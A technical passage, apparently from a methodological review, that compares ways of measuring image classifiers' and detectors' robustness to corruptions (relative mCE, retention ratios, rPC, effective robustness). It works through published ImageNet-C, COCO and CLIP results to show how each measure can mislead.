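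Accuracy losses given as percentages can also be ambiguous, because they may be absolute or relative. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) describes "30-40% accuracy decreases" on degraded images. A decrease of 30 percentage points would take ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 46.1%, while a relative decrease of 30% would take it to 53.3%.

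### Subtracting clean error once or five times

Anyone who implements relative mCE from the 2019 paper has to notice a missing pair of brackets. Hendrycks and Dietterich typeset the formula as

$$\text{Relative CE}^{f}_{c}=\left(\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{f}_{s,c}-E^{f}_{\text{clean}}\right)\Big/\left(\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)$$

Read by the usual conventions, each sum covers only the corrupted errors, so clean error comes off once from a total of five error rates. The alternative is to subtract it at every severity level, which means five times. ResNet-50's results on Gaussian noise settle the matter. Its five error rates add up to about 354.4 points and AlexNet's to 443.0, so the two readings give

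$$\frac{354.4-23.9}{443.0-43.5}\approx 0.83,\qquad \frac{354.4-5\times 23.9}{443.0-5\times 43.5}\approx 1.04$$

The published relative CE is 104, so the intended formula subtracts clean error at every severity level. Subtracting it only once, as the formula literally reads, would also defeat the purpose of the measure, because most of the corrupted error would remain. The result would be 83, close to ResNet-50's ordinary CE of 80.

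Drenkow and colleagues print yet another version in their review. They subtract clean error at every severity level, but they also divide by AlexNet's rise at every level, and then add up the quotients without averaging them. On ImageNet-C, AlexNet would score 75 on this version, one for each combination of type and level. The scale is easy to fix, but dividing level by level changes the result even after averaging, because the baseline's rise at level 1 can be very small. An invented example shows how much this can matter:

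| Severity level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline's rise in error (points) | 2 | 6 | 12 | 19 | 26 |
| Model's rise in error (points) | 3 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 18 |

Adding the rises before dividing gives a pooled ratio of 48/65, or 0.74. Dividing at each level and then averaging gives 0.89. If the model lost one more point at level 1, the pooled ratio would rise only to 0.75, but the level-by-level average would rise to 0.99. That average would make the model look almost identical to the baseline, even though it clearly degrades less.

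### Did robustness improve from AlexNet to ResNet-50?

Hendrycks and Dietterich's main finding from relative mCE was that corruption robustness in itself had "barely changed" despite years of progress in network design. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, but relative mCE rose from 100 to 105.0. They concluded that the gains on corrupted images were "mostly explained by accuracy improvements". In a figure caption, they went further and suggested that robustness had "declined".

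"Barely changed" is the safer of the two readings, but it describes only the average. ResNet-50's relative CE ranges from 62 on brightness to 146 on elastic transformation, and it loses less accuracy than AlexNet on five corruption types and more on ten. Without elastic transformation and JPEG compression, where its relative CE is 132, the average over the other 13 types works out to 99.8.

The finding also does not extend to every later network. DenseNet-121, which feeds each layer's output to many later layers, has a higher clean error than ResNet-50 (25.6% against 23.9%), but a lower mCE (73.4 against 76.7) and a much lower relative mCE (92.8 against 105.0). ResNeXt-50 improves on both networks in all three measures, with a clean error of 22.9%, an mCE of 68.2 and a relative mCE of 88.6. The larger ResNeXt-101 has a relative mCE of 80.1.

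The DenseNet-121 result looks like the case that relative mCE was made for, a slightly less accurate network that degrades more gracefully. But part of its advantage comes directly from being worse on clean images. Clean error enters the formula with a minus sign, and with AlexNet's published errors as the baseline, each extra point of clean error lowers relative mCE by about 3.3 points if the corrupted errors stay the same. DenseNet-121's extra 1.7 points of clean error are therefore worth about 5.5 of its 12.2-point advantage. Only the remaining 6.7 points or so come from fewer mistakes on corrupted images. (This is arithmetic on rounded values, as are the next two calculations.)

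In a later comparison, the clean-error effect accounts for the whole difference in relative mCE. Mitrovic, McWilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Learning via Invariant Causal Mechanisms*, trained a ResNet-50 with ReLIC, a method that learns image features without labels and then fits a simple classifier on top. Its mCE was 76.4, almost the same as the 76.7 of a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, but its relative mCE was 87.7 against 105.0. The ReLIC network had lower clean accuracy, at 70.3% in the paper's accuracy table against 76.1%. If its clean error had matched the ordinary network's and its corrupted errors had stayed the same, its relative mCE would have been about 19 points higher, at about 107.

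Mitrovic and colleagues also trained a second version of ReLIC, using a slowly updated copy of the network as a guide. This version is better on both clean images (74.8% accuracy) and corrupted ones (an mCE of 70.8), but its relative mCE is slightly worse, at 88.4, because it gained a little more on clean images than on corrupted ones. Relative mCE alone is therefore not a sound basis for choosing between two networks.

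### Small denominators

Dividing by AlexNet's rise in error weights corruption types more unevenly than dividing by its error. AlexNet's largest error on any corruption type is only 1.63 times its smallest. Subtracting its clean error of 43.5% leaves rises of 13.0 points on brightness, 17.2 on JPEG compression and 48.8 on impulse noise. The largest rise is 3.75 times the smallest, so in relative mCE a point of error on brightness counts 3.75 times as much as a point on impulse noise.

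Brightness, JPEG compression and elastic transformation, the corruptions that hurt AlexNet least, together have about 37% of the weight in relative mCE, compared with about 26% in mCE and 20% in a plain average. The three noise types together have about 13% of the weight in relative mCE. Relative mCE is meant to measure how much damage corruption does, so it is hard to defend giving the most weight to the corruptions that do the least damage.

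SqueezeNet's results show how much one corruption can affect the score. It loses about 39.5 points of accuracy on JPEG compression, where AlexNet loses 17.2, for a relative CE of 229. Its other 14 relative CEs average about 110, and JPEG compression alone raises the mean to the published 117.9. Any sensible measure should reflect SqueezeNet's poor performance on compressed images, but relative CE counts each point lost there 2.8 times as much as a point lost on impulse noise, only because AlexNet loses less accuracy on JPEG compression than on impulse noise.

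Small denominators also make relative CE more sensitive to changes in the baseline's error rates. If another copy of AlexNet had 42.5% clean error and the same corrupted errors, its rise on brightness would be 14.0 points instead of 13.0. Every other model's relative CE would then fall by 7% on brightness but only 2% on impulse noise. If a baseline lost no accuracy on some corruption, relative CE for that corruption would be undefined.

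### Opposite rankings from the same errors

The next table applies the three measures to the seven networks in Hendrycks and Dietterich's main comparison. Clean accuracy and relative mCE come from published values, and the other columns are calculated from rounded ones.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Mean corrupted accuracy (%) | Absolute drop (points) | Relative mCE | Accuracy retained (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
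| AlexNet | 56.5 | 21.1 | 35.4 | 100.0 | 37 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 33.1 | 36.7 | 103.9 | 47 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 39.0 | 37.1 | 105.0 | 51 |
| VGG-19 with BN | 74.2 | 35.5 | 38.7 | 111.1 | 48 |
| SqueezeNet | 58.2 | 17.9 | 40.3 | 117.9 | 31 |
| VGG-19 | 72.4 | 29.8 | 42.6 | 122.9 | 41 |
| VGG-11 | 69.0 | 26.2 | 42.8 | 123.3 | 38 |

Absolute drop and relative mCE rank the networks in the same order, with AlexNet first and ResNet-50 third. Despite its uneven weights, relative mCE behaves here like a rescaled absolute drop. Retention ranks the networks in the same order as mCE, with ResNet-50 first and AlexNet sixth. The finding that robustness barely changed between AlexNet in 2012 and ResNet-50 therefore depends on measuring the loss by subtraction. If Hendrycks and Dietterich had divided corrupted accuracy by clean accuracy, they would have reported that the share of accuracy retained under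 corruption rose from 37% to 51%.

VGG-11 has lower error than SqueezeNet on clean images and on all 15 corruption types, yet its relative mCE is worse, at 123.3 against 117.9. VGG-11 loses more accuracy under corruption because its clean accuracy is higher to begin with.

### Fixed and proportional losses

Two models are equally robust by absolute drop if they lose the same number of accuracy points under corruption, and by retention ratio if they keep the same proportion of their clean accuracy. A network with ResNet-50's clean accuracy of 76.1% would need 40.7% mean corrupted accuracy to match AlexNet's drop (76.1 − 35.4), but only 28.4% to match its retention ratio (76.1 × 0.373). ResNet-50 actually gets 39.0%, which makes it slightly less robust than AlexNet by absolute drop and much more robust by retention ratio.

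ResNet-50 improves on AlexNet by 19.6 points on clean images and 17.9 points on corrupted images, so about 91% of the clean gain carries over. Absolute drop is unchanged when 100% of the gain carries over, and anything less registers as a loss of robustness. Retention is unchanged when the share that carries over equals the share of accuracy the starting model kept, which is 37% for AlexNet.

The accuracy loss could plausibly be either proportional to clean accuracy or fixed. If a corruption makes a random half of the images unrecognisable to any model, every model keeps half of its accuracy, and the loss is proportional. If a better model still recognises its additional images after corruption, the loss is fixed. This second condition is hard to meet, because the additional images are often hard ones, and the model would have to classify all of them correctly after corruption or offset any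 errors with gains on other images.

Michaelis and colleagues found both patterns in one set of experiments. They applied 15 corruption types at five severity levels to datasets for object detection, in which a model draws a box around each object and names it. The score on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, is average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the model draws more correct boxes and raises fewer false alarms. Most of their detectors consist of a backbone, which turns the image into features, and a head, which turns the features into boxes and labels. The drops below are calculated from the AP scores.

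| Detector | Backbone | Clean AP | mPC | Drop | rPC (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 17.6 | 54.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101 (64x4d) | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 | 56.6 |
| Cascade R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 20.3 | 49.7 |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 20.7 | 20.5 | 50.2 |

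With a better backbone, the drop stays close to 18 points while rPC rises from 50.2% to 56.6%, so robustness is unchanged by the first measure but improves by the second. A better head on the same backbone increases the drop to more than 20 points but leaves rPC at about 50%, so robustness declines only when measured by absolute drop. Michaelis and colleagues favor the interpretation based on rPC. They describe the corruptions, other than the blurs, as a fixed penalty that does not depend on clean performance, and argue that better heads do not improve robustness because a head cannot recover information that the backbone has already lost.

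The last and third detectors in the table have almost identical clean scores, 41.2 and 41.3, but under corruption the one with the ResNeXt backbone is ahead by 2.7 AP. The better backbone therefore helps under corruption by either measure.

Retention also rises with clean performance when every model loses the same number of points. For an 18-point loss, retention is $1-18/A_{\text{clean}}$, which gives 50% at a clean AP of 36.3 and 64% at a clean AP of 50.6. The most accurate detector in the study, Hybrid Task Cascade, has a clean AP of 50.6 and an rPC of 64.7%, which is 14.5 percentage points above that of the basic Faster R-CNN. A detector with the basic model's 18.1-point loss and a clean AP of 50.6 would already have an rPC about 14 points higher than the basic model's.

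### When a high ratio goes with a worse model

Michaelis and colleagues also tested changing the training data. They repainted the training images in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which alters texture but keeps the shapes, and trained Faster R-CNN on the originals, the repainted images or both. The results on COCO follow (drops are again arithmetic).

| Training images | Clean AP | mPC | Drop | rPC (%) |
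| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Originals | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50.2 |
| Repainted | 21.5 | 14.1 | 7.4 | 65.6 |
| Both | 34.6 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 58.9 |

The detector trained only on repainted images has the smallest drop and the highest rPC, but it is the least accurate of the three on corrupted images and, by a wide margin, on clean ones. Someone who used either loss measure to choose a detector for bad weather would therefore pick the least accurate one.

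The high ratio is still informative. On the study's two other datasets, PASCAL VOC and the street scenes of Cityscapes, the detector trained on repainted images again had the highest rPC and, unlike on COCO, also beat the ordinary detector on corrupted images (50.0 against 48.6 and 14.7 against 12.2, respectively). Training on both kinds of image gave the highest mPC on all three datasets. Repainting seems to reduce the detector's sensitivity to corruption, but on COCO it lowers clean performance too much to improve results on corrupted images.

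The ratio and the corrupted score also rank systems differently in Liu and colleagues' results on map construction. The table includes each system's mean corrupted score, calculated as its clean score multiplied by its mean resilience score.

| System | Clean score | Mean resilience score (%) | Mean corrupted score (arithmetic) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MapTR | 62.5 | 55.91 | 34.9 |
| GeMap | 66.5 | 55.25 | 36.7 |
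| MBFusion | 66.1 | 50.83 | 33.6 |
| HIMap | 74.3 | 50.29 | 37.4 |

MapTR has the best resilience score and HIMap the worst, but HIMap draws the most accurate maps under corruption. Liu and colleagues write that MapTR and GeMap outperform the other two in robustness, which is true of the ratio, but a reader who relied on that claim to choose a system for snow or sensor failure could easily choose the wrong one. For the benchmark's 3D object detectors, the ratio and the accuracy under corruption agree. CMT retains 67.2% of its clean score of 72.9 and Is-Fusion retains 62.1% of 74.0, so CMT also scores about three points higher on corrupted data (49.0 against 46.0, calculated from these figures).

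Ratios can also exceed 100%. Michaelis and colleagues trained detectors on clear-weather images from BDD100k, a set of driving videos, and tested them on images labelled as rainy. The detector trained on both original and repainted images scored 27.7 in clear weather and 28.0 in rain, an rPC of 101.1%. The rainy images show different scenes from the clear ones, and often only wet roads, so the ratio mixes the effect of the weather with differences in scene difficulty. ImageNet-C avoids this mixing because every corrupted image has its own clean original.

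### Weak models and the constant classifier

Absolute drop and relative mCE both favor weak models, which have less accuracy to lose. On impulse noise, AlexNet falls from 56.5% accuracy to 7.7%, a loss of 48.8 points that leaves it little more to lose. ResNet-50 falls from 76.1% to about 23%, a loss of roughly 53 points, and gets a relative CE of 107. This ranks it as less robust than AlexNet, even though it classifies about three times as many of these images correctly.

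The extreme case is a classifier that gives the same answer to every image. ImageNet's validation set has 1,000 equally common classes, so this classifier is right 0.1% of the time, with or without corruption. The following table compares it with two real networks and a hypothetical classifier that gets 30% of clean images right and every corrupted image wrong. The last two rows are calculated from AlexNet's published errors.

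| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Corrupted accuracy (%) | Absolute drop | Retention ratio | Relative mCE | mCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 39.0 | 37.1 | 0.51 | 105 | 77 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 21.1 | 35.4 | 0.37 | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong on every corrupted image | 30.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 0.00 | 98 | 129 |
| Constant classifier | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 129 |

The constant classifier gets a perfect result on all three measures of loss, and its poor performance is visible only in mCE. The perfect result is correct in a narrow sense, because corruption does not affect the classifier. The invented classifier is more troubling because it fails completely on any corrupted image, yet its relative mCE of 98 is better than that of AlexNet or ResNet-50. Its failure is visible in its retention ratio, which is zero.

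Retention has its own problem with weak models when a test has few classes, because guessing then gives noticeable accuracy. On a ten-class test, guessing is right 10% of the time. If corruption reduces two classifiers to guessing, one that started at 20% accuracy retains half of it, while one that started at 95% retains about 11%.

When Laugros and colleagues define the robustness score, they note that an untrained network with random outputs would score 1 and could pass as completely robust. Their remedy is to compare scores only between networks whose clean accuracies are also comparable. This works because if two models have the same clean accuracy, dividing by it doesn't change their order, so the retention ratio, the absolute drop and plain corrupted accuracy all rank them alike. But the ratio then adds nothing to the ranking by corrupted accuracy.

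How close the clean accuracies have to be is a matter of judgement. Using 100 ImageNet classes, Laugros and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50, which had 73.3% clean accuracy, with a network trained on targeted adversarial examples, which had 69.4%. Both have a robustness score of 0.78 on brightness. Multiplying the score by clean accuracy gives about 57% accuracy on those images for the ordinary network and 54% for the other, a three-point difference that the equal scores don't reflect.

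*LR0.FM* (2025), a benchmark of image classification at low resolution, instead changes the formula. Its "improved relative robustness" stays close to the ordinary ratio for most models but falls towards zero as a model's predictions approach random guessing, so the constant classifier scores about 0 instead of 1. The new formula has an extra parameter to choose, which sets how fast the score declines near chance. The correction also doesn't help in cases like the detector trained on repainted images, whose performance is poor but far from random.

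The more common response is to report the ratio alongside the numbers used to calculate it. Michaelis and colleagues rank detectors by mPC and require every submission to their benchmark to include clean performance, mPC and rPC. Readers can then see whether a model does well under corruption because its clean performance was high or because it lost little. Any two of the three numbers determine the third, so the requirement requires no extra measurements, and it makes the misreadings above easy to catch. In Drenkow and colleagues' review, 28 image-classification studies used ordinary accuracy, seven used mCE and two used the robustness score, which suggests that most researchers were already reporting the underlying numbers.

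### Is the ratio independent of absolute performance?

Pathak and colleagues use the retention ratio as the main measure in their study of open-vocabulary detectors, which find objects that a user names in text. They justify this choice by saying the ratio is "independent of absolute performance" and so allows comparisons across models and datasets. In the same paragraph, they report a roughly linear relationship between accuracy and the ratio, with fine-tuned models as the main exceptions.

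Both statements can be true if "independent" means only that the ratio does not depend on the scale of the scores, since doubling a model's clean and corrupted scores leaves it unchanged. But comparing models by this ratio also requires that it not tend to rise with accuracy, and the linear relationship shows that it does. A fixed penalty would produce a similar pattern, as it did for the detectors with better backbones, so a high ratio may reflect little about a model beyond its accuracy.

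A detector can have a higher ratio of degraded to clean score than another and still score lower on degraded images. In Pathak and colleagues' results for pixelated COCO images, the detector FIBER-B falls from 49.5 to 30.8, a ratio of 0.62. A version fine-tuned on RefCOCO, a dataset of phrases that each pick out an object in an image, falls from 15.5 to 10.9, a ratio of 0.70. The fine-tuned version looks more robust by this measure but scores about a third as much on the pixelated images. Further training of another detector, GLEE-Plus, raised its clean score from 44.0 to 60.4 and its score on pixelated images from 36.2 to 41.9, but its ratio fell from 0.82 to 0.69 because the clean score rose by a larger proportion.

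Comparisons across datasets can be just as misleading. Under strong pixelation, the detectors have ratios of around 0.6 on ODinW-13, a collection of 13 smaller datasets, nearly twice their ratios on COCO. Pathak and colleagues call this a false impression of robustness and attribute it to the images. About half of the ODinW-13 images contain a single object, compared with about 12% in COCO, and far fewer of the objects are very small. The rPC of Michaelis and colleagues' Faster R-CNN also varies by dataset, from 60.4% on PASCAL VOC to 50.2% on COCO and 33.4% on Cityscapes. The PASCAL figure is also calculated from a different, more lenient score, which accepts any box that overlaps the true one by at least half.

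## Effective robustness and the accuracy trend across models

Absolute drop assumes that corrupted accuracy should rise point for point with clean accuracy, while the retention ratio assumes that it should rise in proportion. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues proposed estimating the relationship from data instead. They fitted a trend to the clean and shifted accuracies of many ordinary models, then measured how far a given model lies above or below it. A shifted test set is any that differs from the standard one, whether because an algorithm corrupted the images or because someone collected new photographs.

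Taori and colleagues treat clean accuracy as a confounder, a variable that influences both quantities being compared. More accurate models tend to do better on almost every test, so a high score on corrupted images may show only that a model is a good classifier. For example, Gu and colleagues had found correlations near 0.95 between models' accuracy on colour corruptions and their stability across neighbouring video frames. Taori and colleagues removed the effect of clean accuracy and found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.5. They also used more carefully checked videos, so clean accuracy may not account for the whole difference.

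### Fitting the trend

Let $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ be a model's clean accuracy and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on the shifted images. The function $\beta(x)$ gives the shifted accuracy that the trend predicts for a model with clean accuracy $x$. Effective robustness is the difference between actual and predicted accuracy:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

A model on the trend scores 0. The trend is a straight line after both accuracies go through the logit transformation, $\mathrm{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, which is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write it as

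$$\beta(x)=\mathrm{expit}\big(w\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+b\big),\qquad \mathrm{expit}(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Linear regression gives the slope $w$ and the intercept $b$, and expit converts the line's output back into an accuracy between 0% and 100%. The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so moving from 80% to 90% counts as much as moving from 50% to 69%. Taori and colleagues report that the logit scale gave the best linear fits. They fitted the line only to "standard" models, which are trained on the usual ImageNet data without any technique aimed at robustness.

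### The reference models are also a baseline

Taori and colleagues use two models to illustrate the problem. Model A is 80% accurate on clean images and 75% on shifted ones, while model B is 90% and 76% accurate. B is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for A, so they would like to call A more robust.

Whether B has positive effective robustness depends on which models it is compared with. Suppose the shift halves the odds of a correct answer in one population of reference models and cuts them to a quarter in another. Both trends have a slope of 1 on logit axes, with intercepts of −ln 2 and −ln 4. B's clean odds are 9 to 1, so the first trend predicts odds of 4.5 to 1 under the shift, or an accuracy of 81.8%.

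| Model | Shifted accuracy (%) | Predicted, odds halved (%) | Effective robustness | Predicted, odds quartered (%) | Effective robustness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 75 | 66.7 | +8.3 | 50.0 | +25.0 |
| B | 76 | 81.8 | −5.8 | 69.2 | +6.8 |

B is less robust than expected in the first case and more robust than expected in the second, although B itself is unchanged. The reference population is therefore a baseline, like AlexNet in mCE, but made up of many models.

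The ranking of A and B by effective robustness is more stable than the signs of their scores. A ranks higher under any trend that rises by more than one point between 80% and 90% clean accuracy, because B's actual lead is only one point. In general, shifting the whole trend up or down can change which models score above zero, but their ranking changes only if the trend's steepness does.

### Relative robustness, and why both numbers should be positive

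High effective robustness isn't enough to make a training technique useful. A technique can lower clean accuracy so much that the predicted accuracy falls further than the actual one, and the model then rises above the trend while getting worse on both tests. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second quantity. If $f'$ is the version of model $f$ trained with the technique, its relative robustness is

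$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

They require both quantities to be positive. A positive $\tau$ means the technique raised accuracy on the shifted images, and a positive $\rho$ means the resulting model is more accurate on those images than expected from its clean accuracy.

The name "relative robustness" can be confusing because $\tau$, unlike relative mCE and the retention ratio, compares two models on the same shifted images and doesn't involve clean accuracy. Newer papers still use the term in different ways. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, use it to compare a forecasting model's error under sensor faults with its error on clean sensor data.

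### What the testbed showed for corruptions

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. They count 78 standard models, 86 with a robustness technique and 30 trained on much more data. These add up to 194, so some models are missing from the breakdown. Their corruption score is the mean accuracy over 38 corruption conditions, each averaged over five severity levels.

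Several models were far above the trend. A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment had the highest effective robustness, at 14.2 points, excluding low-accuracy models designed to resist adversarial attacks, such as the network trained on the strongest noise in the table below. DeepAugment creates training images by passing photographs through an image-to-image network whose internal workings it distorts. A ResNet-50 trained directly on four of the test corruptions scored slightly lower, at 13.3, even though AugMix and DeepAugment never used the test corruptions.

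The paper's appendices give effective robustness and both accuracies for three models. Subtracting effective robustness from corrupted accuracy gives three points on the trend line. To within rounding, the points fit a line with a slope of about 1.41 and an intercept of about −1.85. The table uses this line to calculate effective robustness for other ResNet-50s from their published accuracies, rounded to whole points. Relative robustness is also calculated, with the ordinary ResNet-50 in the first row as the reference. The ImageNetV2 values in the last column are published.

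| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy (%) | Corrupted accuracy (%) | Effective robustness, corruptions | Relative robustness, corruptions | Effective robustness, ImageNetV2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 41.6 | −3 | n/a | −0.77 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 50.8 | +3 | +9 | −0.53 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 75.8 | 58.3 | +14 | +17 | −0.08 |
| Four test corruptions | 72.7 | 51.8 | +13 | +10 | 0.05 |
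| Gaussian noise, level 0.25 | 70.3 | 40.7 | +6 | −1 | 0.28 |
| Gaussian noise, level 0.50 | 64.2 | 39.8 | +13 | −2 | 0.04 |
| Gaussian noise, level 1.00 | 53.1 | 34.9 | +19 | −7 | 0.12 |

The three noise-trained networks show why the second requirement matters. As the training noise gets stronger, effective robustness climbs from 6 to 19 points, while accuracy on corrupted images falls from 40.7% to 34.9%. Anyone ranking these networks by effective robustness alone would put the worst one first. (The ordinary ResNet-50s from the study's different code bases vary between 41.6% and 42.1% on corrupted images, so a relative robustness of −1 is close to nothing, but −7 is not.)

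Effective robustness ranks AlexNet as more robust than ResNet-50, as absolute drop does but the retention ratio does not. By this calculation, AlexNet is about 3 points above the trend and ResNet-50 about 3 below it. Around ResNet-50's accuracy, each additional point on clean images predicts almost two on corrupted ones, so a model that gains only one corrupted point per clean point falls behind the trend.

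Controlling for clean accuracy also shrinks some well-known robustness gains. In Orhan's experiments, pretraining a ResNeXt-101 (32x8d) on Instagram images raised its corrupted accuracy by 11.1 points, from 49.7% to 60.8%. Its clean accuracy also rose, from 79.3% to 82.7%, and the recovered trend predicts 7.7 of the 11.1 points from that rise alone. The largest Instagram model, which held the mCE record in 2019, lies almost exactly on the trend.

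Standard models scatter considerably around the accuracy trend for corruptions, which makes a few points of effective robustness hard to interpret. FixResNet-50, a ResNet-50 adjusted for a different test resolution, and ResNeXt-101 (64x4d) are both standard models with 79.0% clean accuracy, but they score 43.3% and 52.1% on corrupted images. Standard models range from at least 7 points below the recovered trend to at least 5 above it, and AugMix's +3 is well inside that range. Comparing AugMix with the ordinary ResNet-50, at −3, is more informative because the two share an architecture.

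Deciding which models count as "standard" is also a judgement. Taori and colleagues class AugMix as a robustness technique, but they class EfficientNets trained with RandAugment as standard models, even though RandAugment also randomly alters training images. RandAugment raises EfficientNet-B5's accuracy on corrupted images from 60.3% to 63.4%, while its clean accuracy rises by only 0.4 points. Removing such models from the reference group would probably lower the trend at high accuracies and raise the effective robustness of other models there.

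### Do the gains carry over to natural shifts?

Taori and colleagues mainly asked whether corruption benchmarks predict how models behave on unmodified photographs that differ from ImageNet's. They computed each nonstandard model's effective robustness on the corruptions and on several natural test sets, and correlated the two.

| Natural test | Correlation with effective robustness to corruptions |
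| --- | --- |
| ImageNetV2, a new test set built by ImageNet's procedure | 0.25 |
| ObjectNet, objects in varied poses and scenes | 0.06 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single video frames | 0.60 |
| YTBB-Robust, single video frames | 0.50 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst of neighbouring frames | 0.65 |
| YTBB-Robust, worst of neighbouring frames | 0.52 |
| ImageNet-A, images that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 0.02 |

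They concluded that averaging many corruptions does not produce a general measure of robustness. The evidence is strong for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet but weaker for video, where correlations of 0.5 to 0.65 are well above zero. It is mixed for ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, where the correlation is 0.35 across all nonstandard models but 0.76 among those with robustness techniques not aimed at adversarial attacks.

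In the paper's list of models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 ranges only from −1.35 to 2.09 points, a small fraction of the range on corruptions. A low correlation between the two could partly reflect noise in such small differences. Even so, high effective robustness on corruptions does not ensure the same on ImageNetV2. The two ResNet-50s with effective robustness of 13 and 14 points on corruptions are within a tenth of a point of the trend on ImageNetV2.

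Some individual corruptions are better predictors than the average over corruptions. On the released image files, the correlation with ImageNetV2 is 0.56 for brightness and 0.08 for Gaussian noise. But brightness is not a useful training target. A ResNet-50 trained on altered brightness had an effective robustness of −0.28 on ImageNetV2, hardly different from the −0.36 of an ordinary ResNet-50. Similarly, training on altered colour saturation cut the accuracy loss under that corruption from 12 points to 1, but reduced the loss between neighbouring video frames only from 19 to 18.

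### Corruptions without a clear trend

Effective robustness is meaningful only if clean accuracy predicts shifted accuracy fairly well, and for some corruptions it doesn't. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested this on CIFAR-10-C with hundreds of models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks. It transformed the accuracies with the probit function, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, which behaves much like the logit. The linear trend explained 99% of the variance between models for fog ($R^2=0.990$), 94% for brightness and only 44% for Gaussian noise. Several other corruptions had no linear trend.

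Miller and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on a simple model. Suppose two classes of data form Gaussian clouds centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with covariance $\Sigma$, and a linear classifier with weights $\theta$ separates them. Its probit-transformed accuracy is the first expression below, and adding independent noise of variance $s^2$ to every pixel changes it to the second:

$$\frac{\theta^{\top}\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^{\top}\Sigma\theta}}\quad\longrightarrow\quad\frac{\theta^{\top}\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^{\top}\Sigma\theta+s^2\lVert\theta\rVert^2}}$$

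If $\Sigma$ is the same in all directions, the noise shrinks this quantity by the same factor for every classifier, and the models fall on a line. Real images vary much more in some directions than in others, so two classifiers with equal clean accuracy can rely on different directions and lose different amounts of accuracy. The models fall on a line again if the noise covariance is proportional to the data covariance. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, and replacing ordinary Gaussian noise with noise matched to the images' covariance raised $R^2$ from 0.44 to 0.93. This experiment is better evidence than the derivation, which covers only linear classifiers on artificial data.

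They also found that every corruption follows a more linear trend on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, but did not establish why. Effective robustness is therefore more reliable on ImageNet-C, but a paper that uses it should still report the quality of the fit for each corruption. Shi and colleagues suggest using their own version of the measure only where the fit passes some threshold. When $R^2$ is 0.44, the trend with clean accuracy accounts for less than half of the variation between models, so subtracting it corrects for rather little.

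### Models with different training data

Miller and colleagues found that changing a network's settings, training time or amount of training data usually moves it along the trend. Training on a different kind of data can put a model on a different trend line, and its measured effective robustness then depends on the choice of clean test set.

Shi and colleagues demonstrated this with ImageNet models and CLIP models, which learn by matching images to captions. They trained the CLIP models on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, and used ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. With ImageNet as the clean test set, the YFCC models mostly lay above the ImageNet models' trend and so looked more robust. The ImageNet models looked more robust when the clean test set was made from YFCC. Each group looked better when the clean test didn't match its training data, because its clean accuracy was lower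 there and the trend therefore predicted lower accuracy on ImageNetV2.

Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from both clean accuracies at once:

$$\beta(x,y)=\mathrm{expit}\big(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y)+b\big)$$

For models trained on LAION, another set of captioned images, average effective robustness over four natural shifts fell from 5.96 points to about 0 when the trend was based on accuracy on two tests instead of one. Adding a second predictor always improves the fit to the models used in the regression, so results on other models are more convincing. Downloaded LAION models left out of the regression averaged 22.59 points above the single-test trend and 1.30 points above the two-test trend.

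These experiments cover only natural shifts, so the numbers can't be assumed to hold for corruptions. But a corruption benchmark has the same problem with its reference population whenever it compares ImageNet networks with models trained on web images. The remedy also requires knowing what each model was trained on, so it can't be used for models with private training data.

### Outside the range of the reference models

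A fitted line predicts corrupted accuracy for any clean accuracy, even one far from any reference model's. In Taori and colleagues' list of accuracies, the standard models range from AlexNet at 56.5% to an EfficientNet at 84.7%. The list also contains a ResNet-50 trained on defocus blur, which is 31.9% accurate on clean images and 18.2% on corrupted ones, below AlexNet on both. The recovered trend predicts about 5% for it, so its effective robustness would be about 13 points, level with the network trained on four corruptions. That score depends almost entirely on assuming that the line stays straight for 25 points below AlexNet's clean accuracy.

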